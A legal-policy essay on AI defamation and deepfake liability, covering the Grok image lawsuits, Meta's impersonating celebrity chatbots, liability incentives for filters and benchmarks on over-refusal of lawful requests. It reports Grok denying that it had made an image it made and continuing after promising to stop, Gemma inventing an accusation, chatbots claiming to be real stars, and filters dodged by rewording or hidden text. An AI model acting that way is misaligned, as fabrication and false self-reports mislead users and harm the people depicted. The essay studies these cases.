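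The user's joke also does not protect the developer when the defamatory detail has nothing to do with it. Suppose a user requests an ordinary picture of Calder opening a bridge, and the model adds handcuffs. The user posts the picture with a joke about the cost of the bridge. Readers can recognize the joke and still conclude that police arrested the mayor. Section 230 probably would not protect the developer either, because the handcuffs did not come from the user's prompt. Calder would still need to prove fault, and he might have an easier case against the user, who could see the handcuffs before posting.

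Other users ask for satire and later pass it off as real. If the model produced an obvious spoof and the user removed the signs that it was one, the developer gave the joke only to someone who knew it was a joke. The user then published a false accusation, and his prompt is written evidence that he knew it was false. The developer, like a comedian whose satire label someone else crops out, is generally not responsible for the altered version.

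The developer's position is weaker if the user typed "for a parody" and received a realistic arrest video with no label, because viewers never see the prompt. A developer who knows that people use such phrases to get around its filters would also have trouble explaining why it relied on them.

### Meta's celebrity chatbots

A parody label offers little protection when the chatbot claims to be the real person. In August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's platforms hosted dozens of flirtatious chatbots that used the names and likenesses of Taylor Swift, Scarlett Johansson and other stars without permission. Users had built many of them with Meta's tools, but a Meta employee had made at least three, including two "parody" versions of Swift. In Reuters' tests, the chatbots often claimed to be the real celebrities and made sexual advances. Some generated realistic pictures of the stars in lingerie.

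Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company prohibited direct impersonation but allowed celebrity characters labeled as parody. Reuters found some without labels. Meta deleted about a dozen of the chatbots shortly before the story appeared and acknowledged that its tools should not have made the intimate pictures.

A defamation claim over the conversations would be difficult, because a reasonable user would probably not think that Swift was flirting with him on Instagram. A saved lingerie picture would carry more legal risk, since a friend who received it would see neither the label nor the chat. The stars' right-of-publicity claims look stronger, because a chatbot that imitates a singer to flirt with users is not making fun of her or of anything else. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, told Reuters he doubted that the chatbots transformed the stars' images enough to qualify for an exception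 under California law.

Section 230 might protect Meta from liability for the name and description that a user gave a character. The case for protection is weak for the conversation, which Meta's model wrote, and for the employee's characters, which no outside user created.

### The lawsuits over Grok's images

In December 2025, xAI let all X users have Grok edit pictures by tagging it in a post. Grok posted the results publicly, and people used it to undress strangers in photos. Berger Montague's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), which began *Doe v. xAI* on January 23, alleges that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days. It cites a *New York Times* estimate that at least 41 percent of the images probably contained sexualized imagery of women.

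Jane Doe, a South Carolina woman, posted a photo of herself fully clothed. The next day she found that Grok had posted a version of it in which she wore a revealing bikini. She reported the picture repeatedly, but it stayed up for three days and more than a hundred people viewed it. When she complained to Grok, it generated a denial that it had created the image or could edit images.

One of her eleven claims is defamation. She alleges that the pictures gave the false impression that the women had posed for revealing photographs and consented to them. Because Grok's own account posted the images, xAI cannot easily claim to be a host. Users supplied the photographs and the instruction, but the model generated the false body. The picture also had no mark showing that it was fake.

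The context on X could hurt her claim because Grok posted its edits as replies to users' requests. A viewer who saw the request above the picture had good reason to know it was fake, but a saved copy would lack that context. A bikini picture is also less damaging than the picture of exposed breasts in *Kiesau*, although the proposed class includes women Grok showed in much more explicit images.

If Doe is a private figure, she may need to prove only negligence, but she also alleges malice. Her best evidence is an instruction that xAI wrote for Grok and published, under which Grok has "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content" unless told otherwise. It is usually difficult to find fault behind a machine's output, but people at the company chose this instruction, which removes part of that difficulty. The instruction shows that they would tolerate sexual images, but not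 that they expected viewers to mistake the images for photographs.

By late July 2026 the suit had four plaintiffs, including a man whose shirtless photo Grok had altered. xAI, renamed SpaceXAI that month, asked the court to send the case to Texas and pause it during related criminal proceedings, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026). The judge refused both requests, Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports. Those rulings do not address whether the images were defamatory or whether Section 230 applies.

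Ashley St. Clair, a conservative commentator who has a child with Elon Musk, sued xAI in New York on January 15. *Defective by Design* (Baldocchi, 2026) describes her allegations that Grok made sexualized pictures of her, including one that showed her as a child, and continued after generating a promise to stop. She is reportedly suing for defective design and public nuisance, so she does not need to show that anyone believed the pictures. She argues in her complaint that Section 230 does not apply because what Grok generates "is xAI's own creation," according to a copy of a Verge report (2026).

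A federal judge denied St. Clair's request for immediate relief in January, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI's Removal* (2026). In July the judge refused to delay the case's transfer to Texas while St. Clair challenged the transfer before the Second Circuit, Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026) reported.

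### What terms of service can shift

xAI's main response to St. Clair has been contractual. It sued her in Texas for filing her case in New York, which it says violated the terms of service, and has asked the Texas court to keep that suit alive (Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*). X's terms have required users to sue in northern Texas since November 2024. In *Doe*, xAI argued that three of the plaintiffs had clicked "Got it" on a notice of updated terms and kept using their accounts. Their lawyers replied that the company had produced no screenshot of either sign-up screen.

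Judges disagree about how clearly a company must present its terms. In August 2026, a judge in San Jose refused to enforce xAI's terms in a privacy suit because neither Grok's sign-up page nor its chat screen gave conspicuous notice of them, according to PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint* (2026). Terms that do bind a user can move a dispute out of court, as when a court sent Jeffery Battle's suit against Microsoft to arbitration.

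A contract between a developer and a user does not bind a depicted person who never agreed to it. One of the *Doe* plaintiffs, who alleges that her father used Grok to alter pictures of her as a minor, is apparently not an X user. If Calder has no account with the developer, its terms cannot require her to sue in Texas or take away her claim.

The terms can still determine who ends up paying. xAI's rules forbid "undressing or nudifying real persons" and violating a person's right of publicity. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the company sued a Grok user, accusing him of making child sexual abuse material. Under an indemnity clause, which requires users to cover the company's losses, xAI wants him to pay for suits his victims bring against it. Even if xAI wins, the victims can still sue it, and it will recover only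 what the user can afford. Techdirt also points out that Musk had encouraged the undressing trend by having Grok put him in a bikini and replying "perfect." A plaintiff could use that reply to argue that the company did not take its own ban seriously.

### Suits against people who post

Fault is often easiest to prove against the person who posts. Quinn Emanuel observes that the prompts, the outputs and the user's later actions leave a record of what he had reason to doubt. Section 230 does not protect him for words he wrote, and it is a doubtful defense for output he requested. A user who copies a chatbot's invented accusation into his own post might argue that the developer was "another" provider, while the developer might claim that the words came from the user. If a court finds that both contributed to the accusation, neither can claim immunity based on the other's contribution.

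A person can be liable for a deepfake without having made it. The rapper Megan Thee Stallion sued the blogger Milagro Cooper, alleging that Cooper had spread false stories about her and urged followers to watch a deepfake of her on X. The ABA Journal reported that in 2025 a Florida jury awarded her $75,000, including $50,000 for promoting an altered sexual depiction. Cooper has filed a notice of appeal. The choice of claim behind the $50,000 award matters because, under ordinary defamation law, directing people to someone else's video may not even count as publication.

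AI can also hide the person behind a post. Faith Jenkins Lattimore, a lawyer and former television judge, and her husband, the singer Kenny Lattimore, are suing Willie Laney Jr. in Maryland over his YouTube channel, Black Celeb News. They say they saw as many as 35 videos in 30 days in 2025, mostly speculating about their marriage and Kenny Lattimore's sexuality. They allege that Laney used an AI-generated female voice to conceal his identity. Section 230 would not protect Laney for content he created, even if a synthetic voice narrated it. The couple had complained to YouTube without success, and their lawyer blames the laws that protect its owner, Google.

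A University of Tennessee coach's defamation case raises similar questions about AI-generated content. Satterfield (2026) covered the case on November 20 in *When AI defames, is a human to blame?*

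## How liability changes what developers build

If Ruth Calder wins damages from the developer whose model made the parking-garage clip, the developer will probably change the model for everyone. The cheapest change might be to refuse any request that names a mayor, which would block fake bribery clips but also cartoons of a mayor as a pig. A developer that pays for all the harm its users cause but earns little from each of their jokes has reason to block too much. If it pays for none of the harm, it has little financial reason to block anything.

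### One filter under three liability rules

Suppose a small company runs an image generator. In a month, its users make 900,000 lawful depictions of real people, many of them jokes, and a much smaller number of false ones that cause $500,000 of harm. Each lawful depiction creates $1 of total value, of which the developer keeps 10 cents. The developer could add a filter that costs $50,000 a month, prevents 80 percent of the harm and mistakenly blocks 10 percent of the lawful depictions. These figures are invented, and the value of a joke can't be measured this precisely, but they show how each rule would change the developer's incentives.

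Without the filter, society gains $900,000 and loses $500,000, for a net gain of $400,000. With the filter, the 810,000 lawful depictions that remain are worth $810,000, the harm falls to $100,000 and the filter costs $50,000, so the net gain is $660,000. If the developer refuses to depict real people at all, the gain is zero. The filter is the best of the three choices for society, even though it blocks 90,000 lawful depictions a month.

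The developer looks only at its own income and costs, which depend on the liability rule.

| Developer's choice | Net gain to society | Developer's profit under full liability | Under immunity | Under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | $400,000 | −$410,000 | $90,000 | −$410,000 |
| Filter | $660,000 | −$69,000 | $31,000 | $31,000 |
| Total ban | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Under full liability, the developer pays for all the harm, however careful it was. With the filter, it earns $81,000, spends $50,000 and pays $100,000 in damages, so it loses $69,000 a month and does better to ban depictions of real people. Under immunity, it pays no damages, so it leaves out the filter, which would only cost it money. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If courts treat the filter as reasonable care, the developer installs it and keeps $31,000 a month.

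Full liability fails here because the developer pays for all the harm but keeps only a tenth of the value. If it kept 19 cents per depiction instead of 10, it could pay all the damages and still make a small profit with the filter. But a developer can't charge the people who enjoy a parody after someone reposts it.

### When negligence gives the wrong result

The negligence result depends on courts recognizing reasonable care. A jury may see any false picture that gets through the filter as proof of carelessness. If the developer expects to pay for more than 31 percent of the $100,000 of harm that remains with the filter in place, its profit disappears and it bans depictions. A developer that wins every case but spends more than $31,000 a month on lawyers would also be better off with a ban.

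In The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, Eugene Volokh also predicts that companies will limit their systems' output, especially output that names real people. He doubts that juries can tell strong expert evidence from weak. He says software can't reliably tell public figures from private ones, so precautions for private people would also soften output about politicians. Models have improved since he wrote this in 2023, but that doesn't solve the problem, because judges also disagree about who counts as a public figure.

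A court could also require the wrong filter. *OVERT* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether image generators refuse harmless requests, found that, among five models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The web version of DALL-E 3, an OpenAI image generator, responded safely to 82.5 percent of the harmful prompts but refused 51.7 percent of the harmless ones. A filter with those rates would reduce society's gain in the example to about $297,000, less than with no filter. It would also cost the developer about $6,500 a month, so requiring it would in effect be a ban. Real users would probably see fewer mistaken refusals, because researchers choose harmless prompts that look suspicious for such benchmarks.

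Courts can err in the other direction too. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) argues that the *Walters* ruling encourages developers to warn users and reduce errors, and journalists to check what chatbots tell them. The point about warnings is convincing, but the point about reducing errors is weaker. The judge treated the warnings as a sufficient reason to rule for OpenAI, and a developer that can protect itself with a free warning has no financial reason to buy a $50,000 filter.

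Many victims never sue, because they don't know about the falsehood, can't prove their losses or can't afford a lawyer. Under negligence, a developer that expects to compensate less than about 12 percent of the harm earns more by skipping the filter and paying the occasional claim. Full liability can work better when victims recover only part of the harm than when they recover all of it. If they recover a fifth, the developer loses $10,000 without the filter and earns $11,000 with it, so it installs the filter.

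Arbel and Mungan (2023) show mathematically that when judges make mistakes, moderate regulation of false statements often does better than very lax or very strict regulation.

American law also doesn't apply the negligence rule to public figures, who have to prove actual malice. Satirists mostly make fun of public figures, so for much AI satire the developer is close to immune until someone tells it about a specific falsehood.

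### When insurers won't cover the risk

Averages don't reflect the danger of a single large verdict. The developer with the filter makes a profit of $31,000 a month, so it would need almost 25 years to cover an award of $9.25 million, the amount a jury gave Kai Spears. Insurance normally spreads this kind of risk, but Volokh feared that AI companies might be unable to get liability insurance, which would hurt newcomers most because the richest companies can cover their own losses.

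Standard business liability policies in the United States usually cover libel as part of "personal and advertising injury." In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy forms for the industry, introduced optional clauses that exclude such claims if they arise from generative AI. Insurers can add these clauses to any business's policy, not only a developer's, so an advertising agency that posts an AI-made parody may also have no cover. A developer without cover would probably block more output, but this is an inference from its incentives.

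### Whether stricter law makes falsehoods more believable

The example leaves out that a false picture damages someone's reputation only if people believe it, and that the law may affect what they believe. *Free Speech and Cheap Talk* (Hemel and Porat, 2019) describes a "warming effect," in which the threat of liability makes statements more credible because speakers have something to lose. This can improve public discussion, but it can also make the remaining lies more harmful.

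*The Case Against Expanding Defamation Law* (Arbel and Mungan, 2019) gives the example of 100 restaurants that claim to use organic ingredients, 80 of them truthfully. On the way to each restaurant, a customer asks one of its former employees about it. Sixty of these employees are honest. The other 40 would like to hurt their old employer, half a little and half intensely.

Without defamation law, all 40 give bad reviews whatever the truth is. Only 20 of the resulting 52 bad reviews are deserved, so a customer who hears one thinks it has a 38 percent chance of being true. The customers in the example will accept a risk of up to 40 percent, so they eat there anyway and no good restaurant loses business.

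Under a strict law, the 20 employees with mild grudges stop lying because they fear a lawsuit. That leaves 36 bad reviews, of which 20 are deserved. The chance that a bad review is true rises to about 55 percent, and the customers stay away. The law cut false reviews from 32 to 16, but those 16 now drive customers away from good restaurants. Arbel and Mungan call this a "seesaw dynamic."

Arbel and Mungan show that stricter law can backfire, but they don't show that it usually does. The result depends heavily on how cautious the customers are. If they would accept at most a 30 percent risk, they would avoid every restaurant with a bad review under either rule, and the strict law would halve the number of wronged restaurants. People deciding whether to hire a babysitter or reelect a mayor may well be that cautious.

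Some evidence supports this mechanism. In a series of lab experiments, *The Credibility Effect* found that defamation law made people more trusting of reports from various media. The law also cast suspicion on innocent people who chose not to sue, presumably because others wondered why they hadn't. If that happens with deepfakes, a stricter law could pressure a woman shown in one to file a lawsuit that draws more attention to the video.

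The theory fits chatbots better than anonymous clips. Someone who asks Google's AI about a contractor knows which company is answering, and might trust the answer more if Google had to pay for mistakes. But viewers of the Calder clip usually can't tell which developer's software made it, so strict liability for the major developers would do little to help them judge it. It might even mislead them if the best-known tools refused to make realistic fakes of politicians, because viewers could start to assume that realistic clips were genuine. Unlabeled posts gain credibility in a similar way when the posts around them carry labels. Deadpan satire would then suffer too, because viewers would have less reason to doubt it.

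Hemel and Porat also consider letting speakers or victims choose which liability rules apply to them. For example, a developer might accept strict liability for its search answers, which it wants people to trust, but decline it for its parody generator and give up that credibility. A parody label already works a little like this, since a comedian who uses one gives up being believed. But letting the developer alone choose would be unfair to Calder if people still believed the output.

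### Proposals for a developer's duty

Most reform proposals for AI defamation would impose a duty on developers either before release or after a complaint. Volokh tentatively argues in *Large Libel Models* that a company can have actual malice if it received notice that its software was producing a particular falsehood and refused to act. Judge Adams's July 2026 ruling in *Starbuck* leaves room for a similar theory based on complaint letters.

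The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* describes how this duty, which Volokh calls notice-and-blocking, would work. In his example, a chatbot invented a federal prosecution of a man identified as R.R., along with newspaper quotations about it. R.R. tells the company that the quotations don't exist. An employee searches for them, finds nothing and adds the accusation to a list of known falsehoods. Software then compares every new answer with the list and removes any match before the user sees it. Under this theory, a company that doesn't do this fairly promptly is knowingly spreading a falsehood.

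Volokh accepts that this filter would miss some reworded versions of the accusation and block some innocent mentions of R.R., but the company would only have to take reasonable steps. He also leans against requiring a company to investigate when its chatbot accurately repeated an accusation from a credible source and the person accused disputes it. Without that limit, any politician could stop a chatbot from mentioning a real scandal by sending a letter.

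Notice-and-blocking works best when a system keeps repeating the same falsehood to new users, as Google's AI allegedly did with Starbuck. It helps much less with pictures. By the time Calder sees the clip and complains, the comedian already has the file, and stopping the model from making another won't remove the first from the internet. Most of the $500,000 of harm in the example could occur before the duty to block begins.

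The duty could also lead developers to block jokes about the accusation itself. Suppose Calder complains that a chatbot invented a fraud conviction, and the developer blocks every sentence that connects her with fraud. The chatbot would then refuse a comedian's request for a sketch about the mistake. Volokh points out that people who deliberately evade a filter, for instance by asking for a scene from a play, probably know the result is unreliable. By that reasoning, a developer could allow openly fictional requests with little harm to Calder, as long as the output still looked like fiction to anyone else who saw it.

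The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, proposes a narrower duty. The notice would have to identify the exact prompt and output and explain why the claim is false. The claimant would also have to show actual harm, and the developer would be liable only if it failed to act within a reasonable time. The developer would not be liable if the user had put the accusation in the prompt, which is sensible. The requirement to supply the exact prompt is much harder to justify, because the person depicted usually didn't write it. Wolf River learned about the false claims from lost customers, who probably kept no record of their searches.

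A negligent design claim would let a private person win without first complaining to the company. The Volokh Conspiracy's *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* compares this to a claim over a defectively designed product. A plaintiff would argue that the company could reasonably have built the system differently, for example by making it check that quotations and web addresses exist before showing them. In the image generator example, this is the rule that makes the filter worth installing. Its weakness, as already described, is that a judge or jury must decide which design was reasonable.

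Scholars have mostly added to these ideas instead of replacing them. Jotwell, an online journal in which law professors review each other's work, describes notice-and-blocking as building on a products-liability approach to AI defamation by a scholar named Brown. In Volokh's *Prof. John Goldberg (Harvard) on "Large Libel Models"*, Goldberg, a tort scholar, agrees that AI companies are much more exposed to defamation claims than traditional internet platforms, but he finds the prospects for liability "in some ways less grim" than Volokh does.

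The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Stab Theory* makes what may be the best case for immunity, that a chatbot's answer is a valuable first attempt at research which the user can then check. That describes Frederick Riehl, but not Wolf River's customers, who by the company's account simply hired someone else. Immunity would also be unnecessary if developers could offer that first attempt with fewer invented crimes. In the example, immunity costs society $260,000 a month compared with a filter.

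### Blocked names and a withdrawn model

The clearest recorded case of a developer changing its product because of a libel threat is that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had said he went to prison for bribery, when he was the whistleblower who exposed the misconduct. He gave OpenAI 28 days to fix the error. According to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024), the dispute ended in April 2023 when OpenAI agreed to filter the false statements. By the middle of that year, typing his name ended the conversation with an error message.

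In November 2024, users found that the name "David Mayer" had the same effect. They soon found others, including David Faber, the law professors Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain, and Guido Scorza, an Italian data-protection expert. The block applied in any context, so a request for a limerick about Turley would have failed, as would a request for his biography. It did not apply to the version of the model that OpenAI sells to software developers.

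Ars Technica concluded that the names were listed because of complaints about invented facts. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* called this speculation, and the Ars Technica reporter replied in the comments that OpenAI had never disputed the conclusion. The evidence varies by name. Hood had threatened to sue. Turley had publicly complained about an invented harassment scandal, but had not sued and said OpenAI never contacted him. Scorza had written about having his data deleted under European privacy law. Zittrain had made no complaint and didn't know why he was listed. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake.

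Mark Walters was suing OpenAI for libel at the time, yet his name worked normally. If the list were only a response to legal risk, he should have been on it. OpenAI may have thought that blocking his name would look like an admission, or it may have had no consistent policy for the list.

Blocking a whole name is the crudest form of notice-and-blocking. While ChatGPT blocked the name David Mayer, a teacher with a student of that name could not have used it to sort a class list. The researcher Riley Goodside showed that someone could stop a session by hiding a blocked name in faint type inside a picture. Techdirt called such blocks a cheap way to avoid nuisance threats and argued that liability should fall on users who publish output without checking it. That seems right for a reporter who copies a chatbot's accusation into an article, but under that rule Hood would have had nobody to sue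 if readers had believed the chatbot and published nothing.

Google made a larger change in the fall of 2025, though its reasons are less clear. Developers can download Google's Gemma model and run it themselves, and it was also available on a Google website called AI Studio. When Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, asked Gemma whether she had been accused of rape, it generated a made-up accusation and links to fake news articles. She published a letter to Google's chief executive on October 31, and hours later Google announced that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio.

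*Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator's complaint* (Whitwam, 2025) says the change "appears to be tied" to the letter, but Google was vague about its reasons. Google's public explanation, quoted in Android Central's *Google shelves Gemma AI after it spat out a bogus claim*, was that non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions in a tool meant for developers. The timing makes it very likely that the letter prompted the decision. The timing doesn't show that Google feared a libel judgment, since a senator can also hold hearings and write laws.

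Blackburn was not satisfied, and wrote in a second letter that developers could still get Gemma and had already built it into hundreds of applications (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability*, 2025). She also reported that Gemini, Google's main chatbot, did not invent an accusation when asked the same question. She took this as proof that Google's choices, not the technology, caused the harm.

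That is a design-negligence argument, and the comparison is useful evidence that a safer system was possible. But one answer to one question is weak evidence of how often Gemini makes such mistakes, and Google could have fixed that answer after her first letter. A small model that people run on their own computers may also lack some of a larger model's abilities.

Her point about copies is stronger. Volokh's filter checks answers after the model has produced them, so it has to run wherever the model runs. Once others have downloaded a model, its developer can't add a filter to their copies. Such models also make any single company's filter less effective, because people it blocks can use them instead. In the example, the filter costs society $140,000 a month, counting the lawful depictions it blocks, so it is worth having only if it prevents more than 28 percent of the harm.

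OpenAI's changes to Sora, its video app, show that developers also respond to pressure unrelated to defamation. Soon after OpenAI released Sora 2 in September 2025, users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. that his family found disrespectful. His daughter Bernice King wrote that many of them "never rose to the level of free speech," Fortune (2025) reported. She had no defamation claim because American libel law does not protect the dead, but OpenAI still tightened its rules. According to MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025), the company cited "strong free speech interests" in showing historical figures but let their estates opt out. It also strengthened its safeguards against copying living people's faces and voices without consent.

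### What developers allow

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since November 20, prohibit defamation, impersonation and political campaigning. They also prohibit using someone's likeness, including a photorealistic image or a voice, without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity." They don't mention satire or parody. Like France's article 226-8, the likeness rule depends on whether people might think a recording is real. It should therefore allow the cartoon of Calder with a pig's snout. It might prohibit the realistic clip in which she mails herself to Bermuda, even though an American court would probably protect that clip.

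Some of OpenAI's rules for particular tools are stricter. The terms for a voice feature introduced in October 2026 require a person's express consent before a user reproduces their voice, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. The comedian could not use the feature to imitate Calder without her consent, even with a large parody label. OpenAI's 2025 guidance, *Creating images and videos in line with our policies*, prohibited editing a picture of any real person without explicit consent but said the image generator could often depict public figures from a written request. Under those rules, the comedian could have asked for a drawing of Calder as a pig, but could not have uploaded her photograph and added a snout.

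xAI's ban on undressing real people did not keep Grok from doing it on a huge scale. In June 2026, months after the company promised to improve, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit material was still on the platform. Virginia and Oregon sued on November 23, 2026. Popular AI (2026), in *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*, explains that both states accuse the companies of misleading consumers about their safeguards, and that Oregon also calls offering Grok with inadequate safeguards an unlawful trade practice. Neither claim depends on whether viewers believed the pictures. If the suits succeed, xAI will have a strong reason to filter sexual images but no particular reason to treat political jokes carefully.

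Tests in October 2026 show how hard such rules are to apply. After a French politician posted an altered photo of a Muslim woman without her hijab, the *Guardian* asked four chatbots to remove the hijab from an AI-generated picture of a woman. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Grok did it. Google's Gemini first refused, responding that it could not alter real people's appearance without their consent. When the *Guardian* asked it to make the woman look more "western," it produced a picture of her without the hijab. Gemini had applied a rule about real people to someone who didn't exist, then did not apply it when the wording changed. Anthropic's Claude, which has no image generator, answered that it would not make such an edit. A chatbot's description of its own rules may be wrong, and all four companies declined to comment.

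### Whether models refuse lawful satire

The evidence on election images suggests that developers block too little. In *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, Ahmed and Doyle (2026) repeated a spring test on six image generators for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, and found that only one company had made real safety improvements. This fits the example's prediction for developers that expect to pay nothing, though companies may also have loosened their rules because users complained about refusals.

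Refusals of controversial text have also become less common. A 2024 report by The Future of Free Speech, a research project at Vanderbilt University, found that most chatbots refused more than 40 percent of its test prompts (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*). The project's *That Violates My Policies* (2025) reported that some models had become more open by April 2025. Plaintiffs had filed several of the first AI libel suits in the meantime, so fear of liability can't be the main factor in how often chatbots refuse.

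The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, tested political criticism more directly in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026). The ten commercial language models in the study were more than twice as likely to refuse to write critical material about repressive leaders and governments as about others. AP (2026) reported that Claude, for example, would write a pamphlet criticizing President Trump or King Charles but not one criticizing Thailand's king or China's leader.

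The pattern matches the legal risk in those countries. Thailand, for example, punishes insults to its king. But the board could not determine the cause. Slashdot's *New Free Speech Concern* quotes two of the board's suggestions, that the models absorbed biases from their training data and that the companies weighed "risks and liabilities." Training data could explain the whole pattern, because people living under such governments publish less criticism of them. A model that refuses to write a pamphlet might also still write a parody.

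The only recent test aimed at satire is anecdotal. Bryxí (2026), in *AI-Dictatorship*, asked five models for a picture of Elon Musk with a damaged prefrontal cortex, and all five refused. Musk has no known personality disorder, as the models' replies stated, but that doesn't make the picture defamatory, because few viewers would take a crude drawing of his brain as a medical diagnosis. A realistic brain scan with Musk's name on it could be defamatory. One writer's single request can't show whether the models refuse satire in general, jokes about Musk or pictures about health.

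Larger tests have measured other things. *OVERT* covers harmless requests in general, and *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (2026) counts refusals to depict celebrities together with refusals to draw superheroes and company logos. A test of satire would need pairs of requests about the same person, such as Calder taking a bribe in live geese and Calder taking an envelope of cash in what looks like security footage. Each pair would show whether a filter blocks the lawful satire and whether it allows the clip more likely to defame her.
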